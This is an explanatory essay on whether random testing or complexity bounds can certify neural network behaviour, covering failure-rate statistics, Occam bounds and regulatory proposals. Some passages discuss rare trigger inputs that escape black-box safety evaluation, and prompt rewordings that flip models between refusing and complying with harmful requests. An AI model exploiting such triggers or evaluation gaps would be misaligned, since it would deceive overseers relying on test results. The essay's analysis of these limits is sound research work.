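# Whether complexity bounds or random testing can certify the behaviour of neural networks

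## What it means to certify a network's behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by changing them little by little until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed. Such networks label images, steer vehicles and produce the text of chatbots, and the people who rely on them want assurance about how they behave. A certificate is a stated claim about a network's behaviour, together with the assumptions and the confidence under which the claim holds. It could rest on random testing, which infers how often a network fails from a sample of its outputs, or on a complexity bound, which infers good performance on new data from the model having a short description.

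### A function without a specification

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a network as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a second list of fixed numbers and passes every result through a simple function. A common function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. None of these steps is random. A chatbot's replies vary because the software around the network picks each word at random, using probabilities that the network computes.

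A network's function can be hard to work out even when every number in the network is known. Bollig gives two tiny networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, one output and thirteen numbers. The first uses only 1, −1 and 0, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second uses numbers such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These results could mislead a reader into thinking that it always approximates the larger input, but for (−5, −5), which Bollig does not list, it returns 0.07 instead of −5.

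Current language models have far more parts. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives a total of 675 billion learned numbers for Mistral Large 3. Other developers keep the count private, but *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) infers from what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has memorised that it has at least 433 billion. The possible inputs are too numerous to count in practice. Mistral AI's documentation for a later model, *Mistral Large 4*, lists a maximum input of a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if only two different tokens existed, that would allow 2^1,000,000 inputs, a number about 301,000 digits long.

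An engineer can often check ordinary software against a written statement of what it should do. A classifier that tells dogs from cats has no such statement. Writing one would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and as Bollig points out, anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. Narrower properties can be defined, for instance that a small change to an image leaves its label unchanged. But the standard language for writing them down can express only that inputs from one simple geometric region must give outputs in another, and *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) calls for more expressive languages. Safety is even harder to define. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop around a US National Science Foundation research programme, records a consensus that safety depends on context, since a robot that spills water does less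 harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

### Three claims that share one word

Without a full specification, people certify something smaller, and they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

The failure-rate claim states that the network fails with probability below some number p when its inputs come from a stated input distribution, which is a description of how likely each input is. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses "certify" in this sense. It introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, so that a tester can state precisely which distribution a failure rate applies to. A typical specification is that the response is safe with probability at least 0.99 on a given distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. A certificate can also establish that a network fails often. *Lumos* certifies, with 95% confidence,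 that the small language model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

The worst-case claim, which involves no probability, is that no input in a stated set causes a failure. Formal verification tries to prove such claims. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts testing, which checks one input at a time, with proof, which covers every input in a region. The software searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. The region is usually small, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by less than a fixed amount. *Science of Safe AI* lists collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft among the standard test cases and names network size as a serious obstacle.

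The claim most people want is that the network will behave well in use. This claim concerns future inputs, from a distribution that nobody has written down. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A buyer who drives in snow on nearly every trip can learn almost nothing from a low failure rate on those data.

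A made-up example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose a classifier takes strings of 100 bits and gives the right answer except when the first forty bits are all ones. Under the uniform distribution, where every input is equally likely, its failure rate is 2^−40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. It is therefore true that the classifier fails on fewer than one input in a billion, but false that no input makes it fail. It fails on all 2^60 inputs that begin with forty ones, which is more than a billion billion inputs. A tester who tried a million random inputs would have less than one chance in a million of hitting any of them.

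Now suppose that those forty bits hold the serial number of the device that sends the data, and that one hospital owns a device whose number is all ones. The classifier is wrong every time in that hospital. A rare kind of input on which a network behaves differently than it does elsewhere is called a trigger. The failure rate was correct but did not protect the hospital. A proof covering all 2^100 inputs would have protected it, provided that "failure" meant the same thing in the proof as in the hospital.

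### Samples, confidence and held-out tests

To support a claim about a network's failure rate, a tester needs test inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A thousand rewordings of the same ten questions are not an independent sample. A network that handles one wording will tend to handle similar ones, so the thousand results carry much less information than a thousand independent results would.

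A network that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure might still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate were 0.3%, the network would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.0496), and at any higher rate it would do so less often. The tester therefore reports a failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this network's failure rate is below 0.3%. If someone tested many networks this way, the reported bound would be below the true failure rate in at most about one case in twenty.

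Clopper and Pearson's 1934 formula extends the calculation to any number of observed failures. Chaudhary and colleagues and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) both apply it to language models. When a sample in the latter work contained no harmful output, the lower end of the interval was zero, so only the upper end was informative.

The arithmetic also assumes a held-out test, one whose inputs played no part in training or choosing the model. If a developer tries a hundred versions of a system on the same test and keeps the best, luck will make that version look better than it is. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the candidates are instructions for a language model that serves as a safety filter. The method fixes everything else before using the certification data, and splits the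 permitted chance of error evenly among the candidates. With a hundred candidates and a 5% total, each gets 0.05%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, this raises the bound on the failure rate only from 0.3% to about 0.76%.

All of this is black-box work, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level in between, with partial access such as the probability the network assigns to each word. It reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes that as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The choice of method therefore depends partly on what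 access the developer permits.

Black-box testers can be passive or adaptive, in Srivastava's terms. A passive tester draws inputs from the test distribution and observes the network's outputs. An adaptive tester chooses each input based on earlier outputs. This may well find more failures, but the inputs are no longer an independent sample, so the confidence calculation above does not apply to them.

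### Long and short descriptions

Complexity bounds start from a different quantity, the length of the model when someone writes it out. Compare two strings:

01010101010101010101010101010101

11010001101110100010110001011100

We could extend both strings to a million digits, the upper one by repeating the same alternation and the lower one by tossing a coin. A one-line program, "print 01 half a million times", would produce the upper string. For the lower string, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains all the digits and prints them.

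The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. Choosing a different universal computer changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because any universal computer can imitate any other with the help of one finite program (*Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2015). *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it.

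Description length is a practical measure of complexity, defined as the number of bits needed to write a model down in a code fixed in advance. At sixteen bits per weight, Mistral Large 3 has a description length of about 10.8 trillion bits. The complexity of the function it computes could be far lower, but it can't be much higher, because the weights and a short program for running them are enough to compute the function.

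A counting argument proves that most strings have no short description. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. *Most complex things are not very compressible*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, notes that at most 2^101 programs have 100 bits or fewer. Each program produces at most one string, so programs that short can produce only a tiny fraction of the 1,000-bit strings. By the same count, fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

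The counting argument applies to strings chosen at random, but a trained network's weights are not chosen that way. Arbital's example is *Romeo and Juliet*, which is far more compressible than random text of the same length, though it would be astonishing if a tiny program printed the play. We cannot tell by counting alone where a trained network falls between those extremes.

No program can compute the complexity of every string, so we cannot simply calculate a network's complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives a short proof. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, V, which goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than V's own length. But V has just produced that string, so the string's complexity is at most V's length, which is a contradiction. Compressing a network proves that its complexity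 is at most the compressed size plus the size of the decompressor, but failing to compress it does not prove that its complexity is high, since a better compression method might exist.

### The question and four answers

A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a large network accepts. Complexity bounds do not require testing every input, but their guarantee (the Occam bound, which combines training error, description length and the number of examples) is strong only for models with short descriptions, and a file of ten trillion bits does not seem short. Shaw and colleagues concede that the success of large networks might seem to contradict the preference for short descriptions if every weight is counted at full length, but they add that networks are often highly compressible. The question is whether either argument can certify a network that is too large to read.

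Chaudhary and colleagues argue that random testing, in the form of black-box statistical certification, provides the strongest guarantee attainable for systems in real use. Defenders of complexity bounds argue that a network that fits its training data and has a short enough description will provably do well, with high confidence, on new data from the same source. Sceptics think neither argument is enough. Against testing, Srivastava offers a proof that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate a model's risk in use if its triggers are rare in tests and common afterwards. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to deduce a network's average output from its weights and structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out this programme, and its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has so far carried it out for wide networks with random weights, before any training.

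## The case for random testing

Random testing can certify a failure rate for a network of any size, as long as someone can run the network on randomly drawn inputs and recognise a failure. Engineers already certify other machines by their failure rates. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, give the example of jet engines, which occasionally fail. Manufacturers calculate the average time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole engine system. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, apply the idea to neural networks. They add up the probabilities, in use, of all the inputs that a network gets wrong to get its probability of failure on a random demand. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 already contains this measure.

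### When every test passes

The bound of 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests is one case of a general formula. A network with a true failure rate of p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester sets this equal to δ, the chance of a false certificate that they are willing to accept:

(1 − p)^n = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the true failure rate is higher than the zero-failure bound, the probability that a test run finds no failures is below δ, so the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ.

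The simpler expression ln(1/δ)/n is very close to the exact bound and always slightly above it, so it is safe to use. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so testers often remember the bound as 3/n.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. If the network then handles a billion inputs from the same distribution, the bound allows anywhere from zero to about 300,000 failures. That many failures would be acceptable in an app that sorts holiday photographs but not in one that detects pedestrians.

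Increasing confidence takes relatively few extra tests. Raising it from 95% to 99.9999% while keeping the bound on the failure rate at 0.0003 takes about 46,000 clean tests instead of 10,000. Lowering the bound takes many more, because a bound ten times lower needs ten times as many tests, so a bound of one in a billion needs billions of tests.

### When some tests fail

Clopper and Pearson's method covers the case where k of the n tests fail. The upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. In symbols, it is the p that solves

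Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. If k is zero, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^n, and the zero-failure bound comes back.

The table gives the 95% upper limits for 10,000 tests.

| Failures observed | Observed rate | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
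| 0 | 0% | 0.030% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.063% | 629,000 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% | 1.70 million |

A tester who also wants a lower limit splits δ equally between the two limits. The upper limit is then the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. Ten failures in 10,000 tests give a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.184%. The method remains valid when failures are few because it uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation.

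### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

These formulas depend only on the number of tests, the number of failures and the confidence, not on the network's number of weights, number of layers or description length. Their derivation uses only the fact that each randomly drawn input has the same probability p of producing a failure. A thousand tests without a failure therefore give the same bound for Bollig's thirteen-number network as for Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters.

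The accuracy of random testing also does not depend on the number of possible inputs. 10,000 random tests can be informative even when there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and the tester has tried practically none of them. Similarly, a random poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in India as in Iceland, because its accuracy comes from drawing people at random and hardly depends on the share of the population polled.

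The biggest advantage of random testing is that it can certify even a model that has no short description. Suppose a classifier is an enormous table of answers, with no pattern that would let anyone compress it. An Occam bound would be useless here, because the description length would far exceed the number of examples. A held-out test would bound the table's failure rate as tightly as that of any other model.

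The test must still be held out, so the tester has to finalize the network before drawing the inputs. If the tester uses one test to choose among several candidate networks, the result needs a correction for that choice, and complexity bounds start from this correction.

Black-box testing also works on a whole system that contains a neural network. Bensalem and colleagues think this matters because failures of a bare network are too easy to find. They would add a runtime monitor, a program that compares each new input with recorded successes and mistakes and rejects those that resemble the mistakes. They point out that a monitor that rejected everything would make the system perfectly safe but useless, so a certificate should also state the rejection rate.

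Bensalem and colleagues concede that a statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof that no failure exists, but argue that such a proof is infeasible in practice for a system in an uncertain environment. That seems right for a self-driving car in city traffic.

### A failure rate set by a regulator

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want to make sampling part of the law. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence of safety without specifying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. They think fixed benchmarks don't solve this problem, and cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to a prompt's form made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

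Levy and Perl propose certifying a system in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and a perturbation domain, meaning the range of input variation over which the system must meet that rate. For a camera, this might cover glare and scratches on the lens. The developer then estimates the failure rate by sampling, and the system passes only if an upper bound on that rate is no higher than the limit. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which also reflects a public decision about how many accidents to tolerate. Anyone can repeat the second stage with the same settings and may find that the certificate was wrong, whereas paperwork about a developer's internal procedures can't be refuted this way.

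The measurement relies on two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA measures how a classifier handles random changes to a single input. Levy and Katz tested it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. RoMA makes 1,000 copies of each photograph with small random changes and records, for each copy, the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label. A copy counts as a failure if that confidence exceeds a threshold, for example 60%.

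RoMA estimates how often these failures occur by fitting a normal distribution (the bell curve) to the recorded confidences and calculating how much of the curve lies above the threshold. Levy and Katz consider the failures too rare to count directly with a reasonable number of samples. For one photograph, the confidences averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, which gave an estimate that 95.91% of the copies fall below a threshold of 0.6. This method can estimate the rate of failures that never occurred in the sample, but unlike the zero-failure bound, it relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

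That assumption often fails. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 photographs gave confidences that passed a statistical test for normality. For the rest, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every value to a power chosen to bring the distribution closer to normal, and then repeats the test. If the values fail again, it returns no answer. In the experiment that compared categories, it returned answers for 90.48% of the photographs, with average failure rates from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Those averages exclude the remaining photographs, which may well be more fragile.

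gRoMA extends the method from one input to a whole category by averaging RoMA scores over a sample. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images per category and a network with about 800,000 weights. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and each category took less than 21 minutes. The aeroplane images all showed one model, the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the network's training data, so that score says little about aeroplanes in general.

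The margin of error in this experiment was five percentage points, so a score of 99.52% is compatible with a failure rate above 5%, about eleven times the measured rate. Even this margin depends on a questionable assumption. Levy and colleagues calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average when every value must lie in a known range. RoMA scores can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, the chance that the average overstates robustness by more than five points could be as high as 61%. Levy and colleagues report a chance below 0.16% for every category because they assume a much narrower range, five standard deviations either side of the average, estimated from the scores themselves. The flaw is easy to repair, since using about 600 images would bring the chance down to 5% without this assumption.

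The evidence for RoMA's accuracy is better on small networks. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into pieces until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. The models tested included collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons. RoMA's results were within 1% of the exact ones, and it took under 16 minutes on problems that Exact Count couldn't finish in 24 hours.

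The same work adapts RoMA to language models that classify the sentiment of a sentence, by swapping words for others with similar meanings. Random typing errors were harder, because the confidences often failed the normality test even after transformation. Levy and Perl report that two estimates for such errors were still close to the exact values (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). Even so, they don't think a regulator should accept a certificate when the normality test fails, and would instead choose a narrower perturbation domain or count exhaustively.

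Their worked example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10^−9 failures per hour of operation, taken from aviation. They divide this limit among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example illustrates the procedure and contains no measurements. At a limit this low, RoMA would depend on the normal curve being accurate about six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of 1,000 has no data. Its error in the typing test was 0.17 percentage points, which is 1.7 million times the limit.

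Levy and Perl make clear that the proposal also covers only random variation. It doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for a harmful input, or against conditions outside the stated domain. But the two-stage structure doesn't depend on RoMA. A regulator who limited the failure rate to 0.1% could accept 3,000 independent tests without a failure as evidence, at 95% confidence, that a network meets the limit. This method doesn't require assuming a bell curve.

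### Certifying a control system

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per input, a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, certify such systems from observed transitions alone. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") claim, such as the zero-failure bound, holds with high confidence and allows a small share of exceptions.

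The tester defines a safe set of states, such as all speeds between 20 and 60 km/h. A typical certificate then states, with 99.9999% confidence, that from at least 95% of the safe states, the system has at least a 95% chance of still being safe one step later.

To establish this, Wu and colleagues fit a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is negative outside the safe set and at least zero inside it. If no step ever reduces it below a fixed fraction of its previous value, the system can't leave the safe set. A computer looks for a barrier function that meets this condition on all the sampled transitions. The number of samples required is

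N ≥ (2 / (α₁α₂)) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where α₁ is the permitted share of exceptional states, α₂ is the permitted chance of leaving the safe set from any other state, and m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the barrier function.

The formula depends on the complexity of the barrier function, m, but not on the complexity of the controlled system. The method uses the same samples to fit the function and to certify it, so a more flexible function needs more samples. Wu and colleagues describe the sample size as independent of the system's dimension (the count of numbers that make up its state), which is true only for a fixed m. In their experiments, m doubles with each added dimension, and the required sample grows from 15,053 transitions for a two-dimensional system to 114,253 for a seven-dimensional one.

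A plain held-out test can reach the same safety claim without a barrier function. Each trial starts the system in a random safe state, runs it for one step, and checks whether it is still safe. If the system stays safe in all of about 5,530 trials, the overall chance of leaving the safe set is at most 0.25%, with the same confidence. This gives the certificate that at most 5% of safe states have more than a 5% chance of leaving, because otherwise the overall chance would exceed 0.25%.

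Barrier functions are more useful in another of the paper's methods, which gives each state its own bound. In a model of predator and prey populations, this method guaranteed at least a 30% chance of staying safe when starting from one risky state, compared with 44% in a million simulated steps. For a state near the centre of the safe set, the guarantee was 97% and the simulated result was 100%.

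Wu and colleagues also tried their methods in CARLA, a driving simulator. A conventional speed controller easily qualified for the 95% certificate. A car-following controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) did not, even when they allowed exceptions of up to 50%. The state-by-state method produced bounds for this second controller, but they averaged only about 84%, and none was above 94%.

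All these results require the tester to draw independent states from a fixed distribution, here a uniform one over the safe set. But a car could spend most of its time in the few states that the certificate excludes. The guarantee also covers only one step, and a system with a 5% chance of leaving the safe set at each step would more likely than not leave it within 14 steps.

### Behaviour that no test has shown

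Every method so far requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to find. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", applies their statistics to programs, treating each test input as a trapped animal and each kind of behaviour as a species.

The central tool here is the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the species that a tester has seen exactly once. If there are f₁ of them after n tests, the probability that the next test reveals a new species is about f₁/n. The reasoning is to imagine each of the n tests as the last one. It would have revealed a new species only if no other test found the same species, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n tests.

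Suppose a tester sorts a chatbot's replies to 10,000 random prompts into kinds, and 40 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next random prompt produces a new kind of reply is then about 0.4%. If 2,000 kinds had appeared only once, the chance would be about 20%, and the tester would know that the sample had missed much of the chatbot's behaviour.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) concludes that if no test has exposed an error, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper estimate of the probability of an error, because any future error must belong to an unseen species. This holds only if erroneous and correct behaviour never share a species.

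For a failure that the tester can recognise, the zero-failure bound is usually the better choice. In the chatbot example it gives 0.03%, while the Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, gives 0.4%. The bound also has a stated confidence, whereas f₁/n is only an estimate and would be zero if every kind of reply had appeared at least twice. Good-Turing is useful when there is no complete list of failures to check for, as is normal with a chatbot. It can show that unfamiliar behaviour is still likely, even if every reply so far looked harmless.

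The difficulty is deciding what counts as a species. In ordinary software, a tester can treat each part of the program that an input runs as a species. Bensalem and colleagues note that neurons have no comparably clear meaning, and that the number of neurons a test activates may have little to do with the properties that matter. The choice of species can determine the estimate. If every differently worded reply counts as a separate species, almost all of them appear once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only species are "polite" and "rude", and both have appeared several times, the estimate is zero, even if there are many kinds of dangerous advice the chatbot has yet to give.

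## The case for complexity bounds

A held-out test uses up examples that could have gone into training. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that for some learning methods and problems, training on those examples would cut the true error from 50% to zero. A complexity bound needs no held-out examples, because it certifies a network using the data it was trained on.

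Training selects a network for its low error on the training examples, so that error must be corrected before it can be used to estimate the error on new examples. A test score needs the same kind of correction when a developer has used the test to choose among candidate networks. In a complexity bound, the size of the correction depends on the number of bits needed to describe the network.

### The derivation

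Start with a single model that someone fixed before drawing any data. Let R be its true error rate and R̂ its error rate on n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample flatters the model by more than some margin ε:

P(R > R̂ + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

A training procedure chooses its model after seeing the examples, so the inequality has to hold for every model it might have chosen. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so we can divide δ among the models. An even split works for a hundred candidates but not for an infinite number, since each would get zero. The Occam bound divides δ unevenly, giving a model with a K-bit code the fraction 2^(−K) of it. This fraction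 is the model's prior weight.

The shares must add up to at most 1. The Kraft inequality guarantees this for any prefix-free code, meaning one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and their shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly 1. In general, if we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the chance that the record begins with a particular K-bit codeword is 2^(−K), which is that codeword's share. The record can't begin with two different codewords, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. Since these events exclude each other, their chances add up to at most 1.

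Replacing δ with δ × 2^(−K) in the inequality for a single model gives the Occam bound. With confidence 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound holds for all the models at once, so it applies however the training procedure chose one of them. But the developer must fix the code before seeing the training examples, as Langford stresses. Otherwise they could train a network first and then invent a code that gives it a one-bit codeword.

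The bound works because confidence is cheap. Each extra bit of description halves the chance of error that a model may use up, and the price of halving it is a fixed number of extra examples. The same substitution works in the zero-failure bound from random testing. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves this version for models that make no mistakes on the training data:

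R ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Langford credits the Occam bound to *Occam's razor* (1987), by Blumer and colleagues, and to a 1999 paper by McAllester. *Occam's razor* showed that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits any set of observations is also a fast method for learning to predict. Many later papers use a more general form called PAC-Bayes, which covers a random choice among many models and reduces to almost the same inequality for one fixed model.

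### How short is short enough

The table shows how much the bound adds to the training error for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. The last column gives the number of 16-bit weights that would fit in each description.

| Description length K | Added to the training error | Weights at sixteen bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.010 | less than 1 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.083 | 62 |
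| 10,000 bits | 0.26 | 625 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 | 6,250 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2.6 | 62,500 |

A model of 10,000 bits that gets 3% of its training examples wrong has a true error of at most 29%. If it gets none wrong, the zero-error version of the bound gives 14%. For a model of a million bits, the general formula gives a bound of 263%, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that classical bounds are often vacuous for large language models, largely because the models have so many parameters.

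The added term reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. That is 2.9 bits per training example, and the ratio stays nearly the same for larger data sets. Mistral Large 3, at 10.8 trillion bits, would need about 3.7 trillion independent examples to bring the added term down to 1, and 370 trillion to bring it down to 0.1.

### Why any working compressor will do

The universal prior, from Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964, gives each model a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, counting only self-terminating programs. No computable code can describe a model in fewer than K bits by more than a constant, for the same reason that the choice of universal computer matters so little.

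Nobody can compute this K in general, but the Occam bound needs only an upper limit on K, which any working compressor supplies. The bound weakens as K grows, so overestimating K gives a weaker bound that is still true. Chaitin's theorem restricts proofs that an object is complex, but this is not an obstacle because the bound doesn't require a lower limit on K.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) puts this into practice by using the length of an actual prefix-free encoding in the universal prior. Making an ordinary file prefix-free adds very little to its length, because the encoder only needs to write that length at the start. The Elias delta code used here takes 20 bits to write the number 10,000, while the Elias gamma code used in earlier work takes 27.

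*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces how the idea reached neural networks. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used the code length of a network, arguing that if a developer can shorten the code without hurting performance, by training fewer parameters or rounding the weights more coarsely, the network should do well on new data. Lotfi and colleagues added the universal prior in 2022. The certificate applies to the compressed network, so if rounding the weights changes some of the network's answers, the developer has to measure the training error again.

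K includes everything that the training examples influenced. The decoder adds nothing to K if the developer fixed it beforehand, however large it is. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* studies language models that grade the answers of other models. It starts from a finished base model, trains only an adaptor (a small set of additional weights), and counts only the adaptor's bits, because the frozen base model is treated as part of the decoder. With a 10,000-bit adaptor on top of Mistral Large 3, K would therefore be 10,000 bits instead of 10.8 trillion. This works only if the base model doesn't depend on the examples in the bound, and the certificate covers only the task those examples represent.

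A prompt can have an even shorter description. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* treats the prompt as the thing learned and keeps the language model fixed. With a vocabulary of a million tokens, each token of the prompt takes about 20 bits to describe, so a prompt of exactly 100 tokens takes about 2,000 bits. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the error is the training error plus 0.12. This bound is useful even though the system's weights would fill many gigabytes.

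### A held-out test is the case K = 0

If there is only one candidate model, it gets the whole budget. Its codeword is empty, so K is zero and the Occam bound becomes the bound for a held-out test. The two bounds are therefore the same inequality, and K measures how much freedom the developer had to choose a model after seeing the data.

Langford illustrates this with a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If the rule was fixed before anyone collected the data, its true error lies between 30% and 47%, with 90% confidence. Now suppose that the 100 days were training data, and that the forecaster had given this rule a weight of 0.1 in advance, which corresponds to 3.3 bits. The interval widens to between 26% and 51%. (Langford uses the exact binomial calculation here, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality.)

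When a model takes many bits to describe, a held-out test needs far fewer examples than a complexity bound. For a 10,000-bit model trained on 50,000 examples, the complexity bound adds 0.26 to the training error. A held-out test gives the same margin with 22 examples. Langford recommends reporting the bound from a test set, and he adds that bounds based on training data are often too loose to use. But they can still be better when data are scarce. When he compared decision trees certified by a held-out fifth of the data with trees certified by an Occam bound on all of it, the Occam bound was sometimes better on the smaller data sets.

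The shared inequality also gives the increase in the margin when a test set is used more than once. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different moments in training, and picks the one with the best test score. Naming one checkpoint out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which raises the margin from 0.005 to 0.010 with 50,000 test examples. The training run produced the checkpoints before anyone looked at the test data, so the list of checkpoints can serve as the code, and the length of each checkpoint doesn't matter.

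Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, take this much further. They consider a choice among 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, and put the gap between validation error and true error below 3.4% with 99% confidence, though their formula gives 2.4%. They use this bound to explain a finding by Recht and colleagues, who collected fresh test data for two popular image benchmarks. The best models kept nearly the same ranking on the new data, even though the original test sets had been reused for years.

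That explanation is incomplete, I think it is fair to say of any calculation that assumes a list of candidates drawn up in advance.

Developers usually design each new candidate after seeing how the last one scored, so the bound has to count the bits of information they learned from the scores. If a developer follows a fixed procedure for 1,000 rounds and learns only whether each candidate beat the best so far, the final model depends on at most 1,000 bits of test data, and the margin for 50,000 examples is 0.083. If they see the exact score each time, they can learn nearly 16 bits per round, and the margin grows to 0.33.

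### Few models, or simple ones

Cosma Shalizi accepts the Occam bound as a theorem but disputes the idea, implied by its name, that simple models do well because they are simple. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), he argues that the proof works only because there are few short codewords. To show this, he numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For 50,000 examples there are 5,133 such primes, so 13 bits are enough to identify any one of these rules, although most of them are enormous programs.

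His example is slightly less damaging than it looks, because "rule number m^(m^m)" is a short description in a universal language. But he adds that a random list of rules would do just as well if it were equally sparse, and that seems right. Anyone could list 5,000 extremely complex networks today and certify any that fits tomorrow's data, counting its complexity as only 13 bits, though none of them is likely to fit.

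Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the theory gives a reason to prefer simplicity in the class of models a learner considers, not in the individual model. A smaller class comes with a better guarantee, but the guarantee is relative to that class, so if the class contains no good model, the learner will end up with a bad one. The learner has to use prior knowledge to decide how far to shrink the class.

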